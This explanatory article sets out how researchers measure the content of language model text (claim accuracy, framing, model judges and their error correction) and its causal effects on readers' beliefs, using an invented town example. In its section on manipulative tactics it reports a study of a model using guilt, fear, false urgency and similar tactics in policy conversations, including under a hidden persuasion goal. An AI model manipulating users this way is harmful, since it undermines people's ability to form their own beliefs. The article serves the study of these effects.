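# What language model text contains and what it does to readers: measuring content quality and effects on belief

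## The difference between what a text says and what it does

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People use them to write letters, summaries, speeches and campaign messages, and researchers study the output in two ways. Some examine the text, including how many factual claims it makes, how many of those are true, and what it stresses or leaves out. Others measure how much reading the text changes people's beliefs. A researcher can do either without the other, and a text may not change its readers' beliefs even if every claim in it is true.

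Suppose a resident of Norbridge, an invented town, asks a chatbot for a short paragraph in favour of keeping a shopping street free of cars. The request is the prompt, the text that a user or a company gives the model to work from. The model returns this:

> Norbridge closed Mill Street to cars on Saturdays last April. Since then the number of shoppers has risen by 12 per cent, and two cafés have opened. The scheme costs the council £40,000 a year, less than it spends on Christmas lights. Norbridge should make the closure permanent.

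The example paragraph makes about five claims that a person could check against the council's records: the closure, the rise in shoppers, the cafés, the cost, and the comparison with the lights. A stricter reader might count the closure's street, day and month separately. If the lights cost £31,000, four of the five claims are true. The framing favours the scheme. The paragraph omits the side street that now takes the traffic, and "since then" suggests that the closure brought the extra shoppers, though no sentence states this. The tone is confident. These are all content properties, because anyone can establish them from the text and the facts without observing readers.

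It is tempting to add "persuasive" to the list. But persuasiveness is not on the page in the way that the £40,000 is.

### Urging and persuading

The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the standard account of this difference in *How To Do Things with Words*. He separated what a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying it, and what the speaker brings about by saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) gives the example of a warning that the ice is thin. Uttering the words with their meaning is the locutionary act. In uttering them the speaker warns, which is the illocutionary act. With the same warning, the speaker may persuade one person to keep off the ice and encourage another to take the risk, and both of these are perlocutionary acts.

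The word "hereby" provides a simple test for telling an act such as a warning from its results. Under the right conditions, a person can urge someone to shut a door by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that nobody can persuade anyone by saying "I hereby persuade you". Austin noted that one can settle completely whether somebody was arguing without asking whether the argument convinced anyone. He also noted that an utterance may fail to have its intended effects or may have unintended ones, and that no effect on an audience stops a statement from being true or false. So the Norbridge paragraph urges a permanent closure whether or not it persuades any residents, and its claim about the Christmas lights is false even if everyone believes it.

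*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) proposes treating the output of language models as speech acts, with the illocutionary part as the system's behaviour and the perlocutionary part as its impact on the world. A philosopher could object that a speech act needs a speaker who means something, and it is doubtful that a model does. This objection matters less for measurement, because readers will usually take text in the form of a recommendation as a recommendation.

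### Compared with what, and for whom

An early experiment shows how imprecise the word "persuasive" is. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked Americans in late 2022 to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a text. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the effect sizes are out of date, but the design is still clear. In the first experiment, the policy was a ban on smoking in public. Each participant read a message by the model, a message by an ordinary person, or a neutral text on an irrelevant topic, such as the history of skiing.

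Allowing for where people started, readers of the model's messages ended up 3.62 points more supportive than readers of the neutral text. The difference between readers of the model's messages and readers of the human-written messages was 0.26 points. Anyone who reports that a model "is persuasive" therefore has to say which comparison they mean. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, warned that some readers of such studies mistake a small difference between two messages for evidence that either is weak, when both can be highly effective.

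A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Support that rises from 40 to 44 per cent has risen by 4 percentage points, which is a tenth of its former level. Researchers often also use percentage points for changes on a scale from 0 to 100.

Others use standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely a set of answers spreads around its average, and dividing by it lets researchers compare results from different scales. The same result can look larger or smaller depending on which set of answers the standard deviation comes from. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), readers rated how confident the writers of political paragraphs seemed. The ratings had a standard deviation of 24.1 points for paragraphs that people wrote alone and 20.5 for paragraphs written with AI. A shift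 of four points would be 0.17 standard deviations using the first figure and 0.20 using the second.

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from studying a sample of people. The 95 per cent interval for the 3.62-point effect ran from 1.92 to 5.32. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval the same way each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true average effect. The interval for the comparison with human writers ran from −1.60 to 2.12. That interval includes zero, so the experiment does not show which writer did better, though a gap of much more than two points looks unlikely.

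The effect also depends on the reader. Bai and colleagues pooled this experiment with a second one on banning assault weapons and estimated that the model's messages moved the strongest Republicans about five points less than the strongest Democrats, a gap larger than the average effect in either experiment. The analysis was exploratory (they did not set out to test for this gap), so the exact figure deserves some caution.

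*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that current models beat expert human persuaders in written conversation. AI was most persuasive in sustained exchanges, with a median length of 14 minutes, which are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and a friend or family doctor might have done better than the experts did. The effects of both human and AI persuasion shrank substantially within months, so the results also depend on when beliefs are measured.

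### The same reader, twice

A definition has to fix all of these things. The usual one comes from a branch of statistics that works with "potential outcomes", the results that would follow under each of several possible treatments. Write B(i, t) for what reader i believes after reading text t, and B(i, c) for what the same reader would believe at the same moment after the control condition c, which is whatever the comparison group reads or does instead. The effect of the text on that reader is

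B(i, t) − B(i, c)

and the reader effect that studies report is the average of this difference over everyone in a stated population.

No one can ever observe both terms. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic course, and no one can observe how the same pupil would have scored after spending that year on the standard course. A light switch is easier to study, because one can try both positions and assume that the first doesn't affect the second. This doesn't work for readers, because someone who has read the Norbridge paragraph cannot unread it before turning to the control text. Asking for their opinion before and after reading does not solve the problem either, since their answers may change for reasons unrelated to the text.

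The table illustrates the solution with invented numbers. It gives six residents' support for the permanent closure, on a scale from 0 to 100, in both of the scenarios being compared.

| Resident | After the paragraph | After the control text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 55 | +7 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 71 | 68 | +3 |
| D | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| E | 85 | 80 | +5 |
| F | 54 | 51 | +3 |
| Average | 57 | 55 | +2 |

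A real experimenter sees only one of the two middle columns for each person, so can never fill in the last one. But the average effect equals the difference between the two column averages, 57 minus 55, and the experimenter can estimate each average from a different group of people, which is Holland's "statistical solution". The experimenter decides at random who reads what, so the groups don't differ systematically in age, politics or prior opinion.

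With only six people, random assignment can produce very different groups. If A, C and E get the paragraph, their average is about 73, against 42 for the others, and the text appears to add 30 points. The estimates average exactly 2 over all twenty ways of choosing three of the six to read the paragraph. But an experiment uses only one of those twenty assignments, so studies of persuasion recruit hundreds or thousands of people to reduce the influence of chance. Recording everyone's opinion beforehand and adjusting for it, as Bai and colleagues did, removes much of the remaining random variation.

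The average also hides differences between readers. In the table, the paragraph put resident D off, but an experiment that correctly reported +2 would not reveal this. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) also explicitly assumes that one person's beliefs don't depend on which text other people received. This is plausible for strangers filling in a survey but much less so for neighbours in a small town.

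*The Confounder Trap* (2026) explains that randomly assigning whole documents and comparing average outcomes is enough to estimate a document's effect. This does not show which feature of the document caused the effect. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of voters who rate a political candidate after reading a description that may mention military service. Descriptions that mention it will usually differ in other ways from those that do not, so isolating the effect of military service takes further assumptions or a different design.

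### Three senses of "known in advance"

Developers, regulators and campaigners would like to know how a text will affect readers before it does so. "Before" can mean three moments, and different evidence is available at each.

The earliest is before the text exists, when only a description of the model and perhaps the prompt are available. At each step a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually draws one of them at random. A thousand runs of the Norbridge prompt may therefore produce a thousand different paragraphs, perhaps 150 of them with a false comparison of costs. Before generation, then, even a content property is only a rate, in this example a 15 per cent chance of that error. The reader effect becomes an average over texts as well as over readers. *Text-Transport* (2023) defines it this way, as people's average response when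 the texts they read come from a given distribution.

Developers can shift that distribution. After training a model on a large body of text, they train it further on how to respond, and this post-training affects its tone and caution, among other things. Post-training often uses a reward model, a second model that scores outputs and is typically trained on people's ratings of earlier outputs. Developers can also use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several drafts. Röttger and colleagues did this to try to stop AI assistance from making writers' political views look more extreme than they were. It reduced the distortion, but writers became less willing to accept the text. Prompting the model to preserve the writer's stance had produced no significant improvement.

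In the same research, three different models shifted readers' impressions of the writer by almost the same amount, between 8.6 and 8.8 points on average across twenty rating scales. The shift depended more on what the writer supplied. It averaged 10.5 points when the model received only a number for the writer's opinion, and 4.8 when it received a full paragraph to rewrite. Knowing the task therefore helped predict the average shift in readers' impressions. However, the ratings measured impressions of the writer, not changes in what readers believe about the policy, and an average over thousands of paragraphs is a poor guide to the effect of any single paragraph.

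Once the model has produced a paragraph, a checker can verify its content, for example by looking up the lighting budget. Until someone reads the paragraph, its effect on readers still has to be forecast, and both people and language models do this imperfectly. The visible features of a message are of limited help. O'Keefe and Hoeken collected 1,149 studies covering 30 choices that a persuader might make, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. They expressed each result as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two things go together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The median of the 30 average correlations was about 0.10, which corresponds to a gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size.

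The results also varied widely between studies. For humour, the average correlation was 0.119, with a confidence interval of 0.060 to 0.178, so it probably helps on average. But the prediction interval, the plausible range for the next single study, ran from −0.300 to 0.500, so humour could easily backfire in that study. For 28 of the 30 choices, this interval included effects in both directions. One of the two exceptions was the amount of evidence, where more was reliably better. All of this research predates today's language models and concerns differences between versions of a message, so it does not rule out better forecasts for particular texts. It does suggest that a list of features will not be enough to make those forecasts.

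The latest moment is after a trial but before wide release. The council could show the paragraph to a few hundred residents, with a control group, before printing it on a leaflet for every household. The trial would measure the effect on those readers, leaving open whether it carries over to everybody else. A trial of several drafts is more useful when their effects differ more. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* gives a best guess that the standard deviation of messages' true effects is 0.4 times the average effect. If the average draft moves people by 3 points, the drafts would then typically lie a little over a point above or below that, and choosing the best one would bring a modest gain. Three studies of political videos found much larger ratios, with a median of 0.95. If drafts vary that much, some may have no effect, and a council that skips the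 trial could well print one of them.

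## Measuring what the text contains

To collect texts to measure, researchers write a set of prompts, run each one repeatedly to capture the variation between answers, and keep every answer. If 15 per cent of the Norbridge paragraphs contain the false comparison with the Christmas lights, a sample of 20 paragraphs has about a 4 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. A sample of 100 would usually estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points. The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the sample size, because a model may make more factual errors when a user asks it to argue a case than when it answers a neutral question.

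The researcher then splits each text into claims, checks every claim against sources, scores it, and averages the scores.

### Splitting a text into claims

Most paragraphs are partly right, so a single verdict on a whole paragraph is not very informative. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that uses a language model to break an answer into statements that a checker can look up one at a time. Claimify splits the answer into sentences, removes unverifiable content, resolves ambiguous wording, and rewrites the rest as claims that make sense on their own.

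In the Norbridge paragraph, the last sentence ("Norbridge should make the closure permanent") is removed at the second stage because it is a recommendation. *TriQua* (2026), another checking method, also excludes advice, along with navigational text such as "Here is the summary". *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that an extractor that treats everything as checkable will pull in examples and hypotheticals, which may then unfairly count against the text.

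The third stage is harder because a sentence can be ambiguous. "The number of shoppers has risen by 12 per cent" could refer to Mill Street or the whole town, and to Saturdays or the whole week. Claimify checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation, given the context. If so, it can add the missing words in square brackets. If not, it discards the entire sentence, which would also remove the claim about the two new cafés.

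Rewriting claims to stand alone can also change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. If an extractor reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker could find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was right. They propose testing for missing context by checking whether adding it back would change the verdict.

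An extractor can also correct mistakes in the claims it is supposed to copy. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) prompts the extractor to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong or contradicts another. The same prompt limits the list to ten claims or four per sentence, whichever is fewer. A limit like this may have little effect on an estimate of the share of claims that are true, but it would make a count of the claims in long answers too low.

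Models seem to extract claims from text well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked by hand 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated its source, and the model had missed three others.

It is less clear what should count as a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label 6,490 sentences as containing a factual claim or not. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative below that. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements.

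There is also no correct number of claims in a text. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, one for each state. But each of these also implies that the state has implemented a ban of some kind, and that the state exists. Metropolitansky and Larson concluded that splitting has no clear endpoint, and their criteria for a good extractor don't include how finely it splits claims.

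### Scoring the Norbridge paragraph

The two basic scores are simple fractions:

share of accurate claims = claims judged accurate ÷ claims checked

information density = checkable claims made ÷ conversations

If the lights cost £31,000, as before, only the comparison is false, but the share of accurate claims still depends on the extractor.

| Way of splitting the paragraph | Claims | Accurate | Share |
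|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per factual sentence | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Closure, shoppers, cafés, cost, comparison | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| As above, with the closure's street, day and month separate | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Five claims, minus the "ambiguous" sentence on shoppers and cafés | 3 | 2 | 67% |

None of these is a mistake, so accuracy shares can only be compared between texts processed by the same extractor. A writer could also raise the share by adding easy true details, without correcting anything.

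The checking also produces errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system had wrongly accepted some statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts. It also notes that evidence from the web may date from a different time than the claim. For example, if the lights cost £45,000 the year before, that year's budget would make the false comparison look true.

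If the conversation ended with this paragraph, its information density would be five, using the count in the second row. Despite its name, the measure does not divide by the length of the text, so a conversation can score higher just by being longer.

There are also two ways to average accuracy over conversations. Suppose one conversation contains two claims, both accurate, and another contains twenty, ten of them accurate. Pooling the claims gives 12 out of 22, or 55 per cent, while averaging the two conversations' shares gives 75 per cent. A study should report which method it used, because the results will differ whenever conversations with more claims are less accurate.

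### Half a million claims about politics

In the largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They found that conversations with more facts persuade better. To test this, they needed to count and check the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, far too many to do by hand.

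Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract claims from each message separately, which yielded 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, or about five per conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to any sources it had used. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 per cent did. The mean rating was 77. This cut-off treats a claim rated 55 the same as one rated 95, but they report that using the full scale led to essentially the same conclusions. To compare models, they averaged each conversation's share of accurate claims, leaving out conversations with no claims.

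To test the procedure, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages. The model's claim counts correlated with theirs at 0.87 (95 per cent interval 0.84 to 0.90), and its accuracy ratings at 0.84 (0.79 to 0.88).

These results are good, but they have some limits. A correlation ignores consistent over- or undercounting, so a model that found twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message would still have a correlation of 1. The researchers also chose the 198 messages to be evenly spread from no claims to ten and from low accuracy to high. This is a sensible way to test the whole range, but it tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would, because the average message in the study had fewer than one claim.

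The most important limit is that all 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while some of the most striking results concern other models. For example, 62 per cent of the March 2025 version's claims were accurate when it was prompted to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Only a large change in the checker's error rate could produce a 16-point gap on its own, so the drop is probably real. Gaps of two or three points between models are much less reliable.

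### A judge for eight manipulative tactics

Some properties of a text can't be checked against a public record. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used eight manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model, the judge, read every response and labelled any tactics it found.

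The main measure was the share of responses with at least one tactic. It was 30.3 per cent when the model was told to use such tactics, and 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal of winning people over. These figures measure how often the model used the tactics, not their effect on anyone's beliefs.

To test the judge, Akbulut and colleagues built a validation set of 499 model turns from 271 conversations, with 5,401 labels from crowd-workers and further labels from experts and their own team. On clear examples, each labelled by two to five outside experts, the judge's accuracy (the share of all its decisions that were right) was 0.948. Its precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) was 0.928, and its recall (the share of real cases that it found) was 0.938.

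The researchers also assembled a harder set with no obvious negatives, using up to 100 responses per tactic that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On this set, the judge's accuracy against human labels was 0.573, not much better than chance, and its precision was 0.699.

Finally, experts labelled a small number of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues infer that the judge identifies the tactics more consistently than laypeople do. They may be right, but 0.15 is still close to chance. It seems at least as likely that neither people nor models classify the borderline cases consistently. An appeal to fear, for instance, involves "exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones", and people can disagree about when a warning becomes an exaggeration.

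The judge can therefore distinguish blatant manipulation from no manipulation, and its rates are reliable to the extent that real conversations are clear cases. The validation figures do not show how many of the responses behind the 8.8 per cent were borderline.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a good judge distorts rates, and the distortion is worst when the thing it looks for is rare. Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, which is the same as recall, is the probability that it flags a response that contains the tactic. Specificity is the probability that it leaves a response without the tactic alone. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

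observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models.

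Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If it flags 9 per cent of responses, the true rate is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75, or about 5 per cent. In 1,000 responses, about 53 contain the tactic, and the judge flags 43 of them. It also flags 47 of the 947 responses that don't contain it, so more than half of its 90 flags are wrong. If it flags 30 per cent, the true rate is about 33 per cent, because it now misses more real cases than it flags falsely. This judge overstates any true rate below 20 per cent and understates any above it. If the two rates came from two conditions in a study, the observed rates would differ by a factor of 3.3, but the true rates would differ by a factor of about six.

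The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from hand-labelled responses. Suppose the researcher has labelled 100 responses that contain the tactic and 100 that don't. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the corrected estimate of 5 per cent runs from zero to about 10 per cent, no matter how many more responses the judge classifies. The researcher has to label more responses to narrow it.

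The formula does not apply directly to Akbulut and colleagues' results, because they tested the judge one tactic at a time, while the 8.8 per cent counts responses with any of eight tactics. If their figures for clear examples come from one pooled set, they imply a specificity of about 0.95. Applying the formula with that value would reduce the 8.8 per cent to about 5 and barely change the 30.3. But with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each tactic, and independent errors, the judge would flag about a third of responses containing none of the tactics. It flagged far fewer, so false alarms must have been rarer in the real conversations than in the validation set. Measuring how much rarer would require hand-labelling a sample of those conversations.

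*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that looks for faults in automated customer transactions and catches only about a fifth of the kinds of fault. With a sensitivity that low, a reported fault rate of 10 per cent could mean a true rate of 29 to 56 per cent. The paper gives this range only as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity by kind of fault, while the reported rate is per turn. Its firmer conclusion is that a rate near zero from such a judge is almost no guide to how common faults are.

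*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between models can also go wrong when a researcher estimates a judge's error rates once and uses them for every model. The formula that corrects for these errors divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, so a weak judge magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In a test with biology questions, this number was 0.38 for one judge when it marked answers by Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using shared error rates for biology produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign, which made the better model look worse.

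Published studies often have to assume that a judge's error rates on labelled text also hold for other text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. It estimated the judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 labelled pairs, and used these estimates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human-written comments, and the paper describes its assumption that the error rates hold for such pairs as plausible but untested. Studies that test a judge on one model's text and report results for several models implicitly make the same kind of assumption.

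### Coding framing and rhetoric

Measuring only claims and blatant tactics misses much of what a text does. The Norbridge paragraph compares the scheme's £40,000 cost with spending on Christmas lights, which makes it sound trivial. A comparison with the library's book budget might make it sound like a lot. Researchers mainly code such choices with either lists of words and rules or a model judge that is given a set of definitions.

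*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. Its index has 15 dimensions in three groups. Appeals to reason include evidence, specificity and acknowledging the opponent's view. Appeals to credibility include authority and politeness, and appeals to emotion include sentiment, urgency and propaganda. The dimensions are divided into 55 narrower features, which software detects with word lists and rules. The software records some features only as present or absent. For the rest, it counts matches per 100 words, r, and converts them to a score of 1 − e^(−0.5r), which rises quickly, then levels off towards 1. Two matches per 100 words give a score of 0.63.

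If a feature for statistics detected "12 per cent" and "£40,000" in the 48-word Norbridge paragraph, r would be about 4.2 and the score about 0.88, even if both numbers were false. Gong and colleagues state explicitly that the index measures the appearance of evidence, not whether a claim is true.

The index illustrates the difference between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to. Bathroom scales that always show three kilos too many are reliable but not valid. The index uses fixed word lists and rules, so it gives the same text the same score every time. When Gong and colleagues split the word lists into halves and scored texts with each half, the scores for the dimensions correlated at 0.97. These results show that the index is reliable, but not that its "urgency" score measures urgency. To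 test validity, Gong and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, one with a high score and one with a low score, without revealing which was which, and asked which text showed more of the quality in question. People agreed with the index in 86.2 per cent of 289 comparisons. That is decent evidence of validity, although telling a high-scoring text from a low-scoring one is easier than ranking two similar texts. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that word lists are poor at detecting implicit framing, irony and sarcasm.

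*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) used a model judge to look for 40 persuasive techniques in conversations where users ask for everyday information and advice. It simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, with a language model playing the user. The judge found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 turns it labelled. The most common were "logical appeal", in 68.9 per cent of turns, and framing, in 34.3 per cent.

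A measure that is positive for 99.96 per cent of turns barely distinguishes between them. The rate is so high because the definitions are broad. One worked example in the judge's instructions labels an explanation of how nicotine patches work as a logical appeal, and by that standard almost any useful answer is persuasion. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that finding a technique in a message does not mean the message persuades.

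The individual labels are also unreliable. Two experts labelled 53 responses and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by kappa, a statistic similar to alpha, was 0.847 with all decisions pooled. It was only 0.597 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that they agreed less about the rare ones. In early tests, one candidate judge found more techniques than the experts did and another found fewer, so the researchers asked for up to three techniques per turn and accepted a label if either expert had used it. Even so, the best judge's precision was 58.3 per cent, meaning that roughly four in ten of its labels matched neither expert. The 34.3 per cent figure for framing is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

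Labels for framing are less reliable than checks of claims. Two people who disagree about the cost of the Christmas lights can look it up, but if they disagree about whether mentioning the lights is framing or a fair comparison, they can only reread the sentence. The categories also overlap, so one coder may call the comparison "evidence" and another "framing" even when both are careful. And framing depends on what a text leaves out. Nobody can tell from the paragraph alone that a side street now takes the traffic, so coders who know different things about Norbridge will see different frames.

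Better instructions and practice can improve agreement, as they did for the annotators who labelled factual claims. Agreement also depends on the material. In the audit's repeat of the exercise with 65 Reddit comments written by people, the kappa that counts every technique equally was 0.906. But high agreement may only mean that the coders have learned the same convention.

### What a quality score mixes together

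In many evaluations, people or a model judge just give each answer a single rating for quality. That rating usually combines accuracy, relevance, clarity, completeness and style, in proportions that differ between raters.

Suppose a rater gives the Norbridge paragraph 3 out of 5 for accuracy, 5 for relevance, 5 for clarity, 2 for completeness and 5 for style, an average of 4. A clumsier version without the false comparison might get 5, 5, 4, 2 and 3, an average of 3.8. The paragraph with the false comparison scores higher, and anyone who sees only the averages can't tell why.

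Asking separately about accuracy helps only if raters can ignore the text's other qualities. Gong and colleagues, citing Reber and Schwarz (1999), note that people often mistake easy-to-read text for accurate text. Raters who share this habit will agree but err in the same direction, so their ratings will be reliable but not valid. The finding long predates chatbots, whose writing is nearly always fluent. To measure the bias today, a researcher would show people the same claims in polished, confident prose and in plain, hesitant prose, then compare their ratings of correctness.

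Akbulut and colleagues' study offers more recent but less direct evidence. After the policy conversations, participants rated the model on a five-point scale. The average rating for being knowledgeable was 4.36 when the model had instructions to manipulate and 4.32 when it had only the hidden goal. For helpfulness, the scores were 4.24 and 4.25. Yet the judge had found manipulative tactics more than three times as often in the first group. Participants did rate the first model as slightly less balanced, at 3.50 against 3.70. These results show that helpfulness ratings can barely change even when the content changes a great deal. They don't show that people misjudge correctness, because manipulative tactics are not the same as factual errors.

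The safest way to keep a paragraph's style from affecting its accuracy score is to give the fact-checker a list of its bare claims without the paragraph itself.

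## Measuring what readers come to believe

Measuring a text's effect on belief requires readers, whereas its accuracy can be scored by checking a list of its claims against records. Researchers usually recruit people, record what they believe, randomly assign them to read the text or something else, record their beliefs again, and ask once more some weeks later. Scientific American describes an experiment of this kind by David Rand and colleagues, who asked more than 2,000 American adults to rate their preference in the 2024 presidential election from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated their preference again. Preferences moved a couple of points towards the candidate the model argued for, and many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

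### A leaflet and three groups of residents

Suppose Norbridge council turns its paragraph into a leaflet and recruits 1,200 residents to test it. All of them rate their support for the permanent closure from 0 to 100. A computer then picks 400 at random to read the council's leaflet and 400 to read a rival leaflet, which a cycling club has written for the same cause. The other 400 read nothing, which makes them a blank control. These are the average ratings:

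| Group | Before | Straight after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's leaflet | 50 | 61 | 56 |
| Rival leaflet | 50 | 58 | 55 |
| Nothing (blank control) | 50 | 51 | 52 |

The standard estimate of an effect is the difference in means:

estimated effect = average final answer after the text − average final answer in the comparison group

Measured straight after reading, the council's leaflet has an effect of 10 points against the blank control (61 − 51) and 3 points against the rival leaflet (61 − 58). Both figures are right, because the council gains 10 points by printing its leaflet instead of nothing and 3 points by printing it instead of the club's.

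The third figure in the table, the 11-point rise among people who read the council's leaflet, is the least useful because it includes the one-point rise seen even among residents who read nothing. Published studies sometimes report this kind of figure. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that messages written by a model moved 1,601 Americans' support for various policies by 9.74 points on average. Everyone in the study read a message, so this is a before-and-after change and isn't comparable with the 3.62 points that Bai and colleagues measured against a neutral text. The topics also differed. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that people rarely discuss, such as geoengineering research, so that readers would be open to persuasion.

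Before-and-after changes are especially likely to mislead when a study only admits people who hold a belief strongly. Some of them will have given an unusually high first rating, and their next rating will tend to be lower whatever they read. A control group shows how large this drift is. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory about Covid-19 that they believed, and excluded anyone whose confidence in it was below 50 per cent. A model then argued against the theory or, in the control group, chatted about experiences with the fire department. Confidence rose by 0.8 points in the control group and fell by 7.1 among people who knew they were debating an AI, so drift can't explain the fall.

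In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with Americans about economic misconceptions, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconceptions fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 in their control group. That group also talked to ChatGPT, but without first seeing the warning about political bias that others saw, so some of the drop could have happened without the conversation. This doesn't affect the comparison between people who saw the warning and people who didn't, because any such change would be equal in both groups.

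### What the first measurement adds

Random assignment makes the difference in means correct on average even without a first measurement, which serves to reduce the noise from chance differences between the groups. The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, which is the standard deviation that an estimate would have if the researcher could repeat the whole experiment many times. For a difference between two groups of n people, with a standard deviation of σ in each, it is

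standard error = σ × √(2/n)

If σ is 25 points and n is 400, the standard error is about 1.8. The 95 per cent interval for the council leaflet's 3-point lead over its rival runs from −0.5 to 6.5, so the council can't be sure its leaflet is better.

The researcher can get a more precise estimate by fitting an equation that predicts each person's final answer from their first answer and their group. The coefficient for the group is the estimated effect, and the only noise is the variation that the first answers fail to predict, which can be a small part of the total. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, before and after a chat with an adviser. Their results imply that the first answer accounted for about 69 per cent of the variation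 in the second. If opinions in Norbridge were equally stable, the interval for the 3-point lead would shrink to between 1.1 and 4.9, which excludes zero.

Comparing the average change in each group also uses the first answers. But if opinions are so unstable that the correlation between first and final answers is below 0.5, this method is less precise than comparing the final answers alone.

Asking first has drawbacks too. It tells people what the study is about, and someone who has just written down "50" may be reluctant to write "65" ten minutes later. Maier and colleagues asked for a first amount only from people who went on to receive advice, so their comparison between advice and no advice also compares people who had already named an amount with people who hadn't.

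### What counts as a change of mind

The council could ask residents whether they support the closure (an attitude), what the scheme costs (a factual answer), or whether they would sign a petition for it (an intention). It could also give them a petition and count the signatures (behaviour). A leaflet can affect any one of these without the others. A resident may learn that the scheme costs £40,000 and oppose it more strongly.

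Behaviour is the hardest to measure and often the most informative. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* recorded one small behaviour, whether people clicked on a link to read more about an issue. Maier and colleagues recorded how people divided the £97, which the lottery winner would actually receive. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People found the model's advice far more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations, and the model wrote about eight times as many words. Yet average donations did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, at £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

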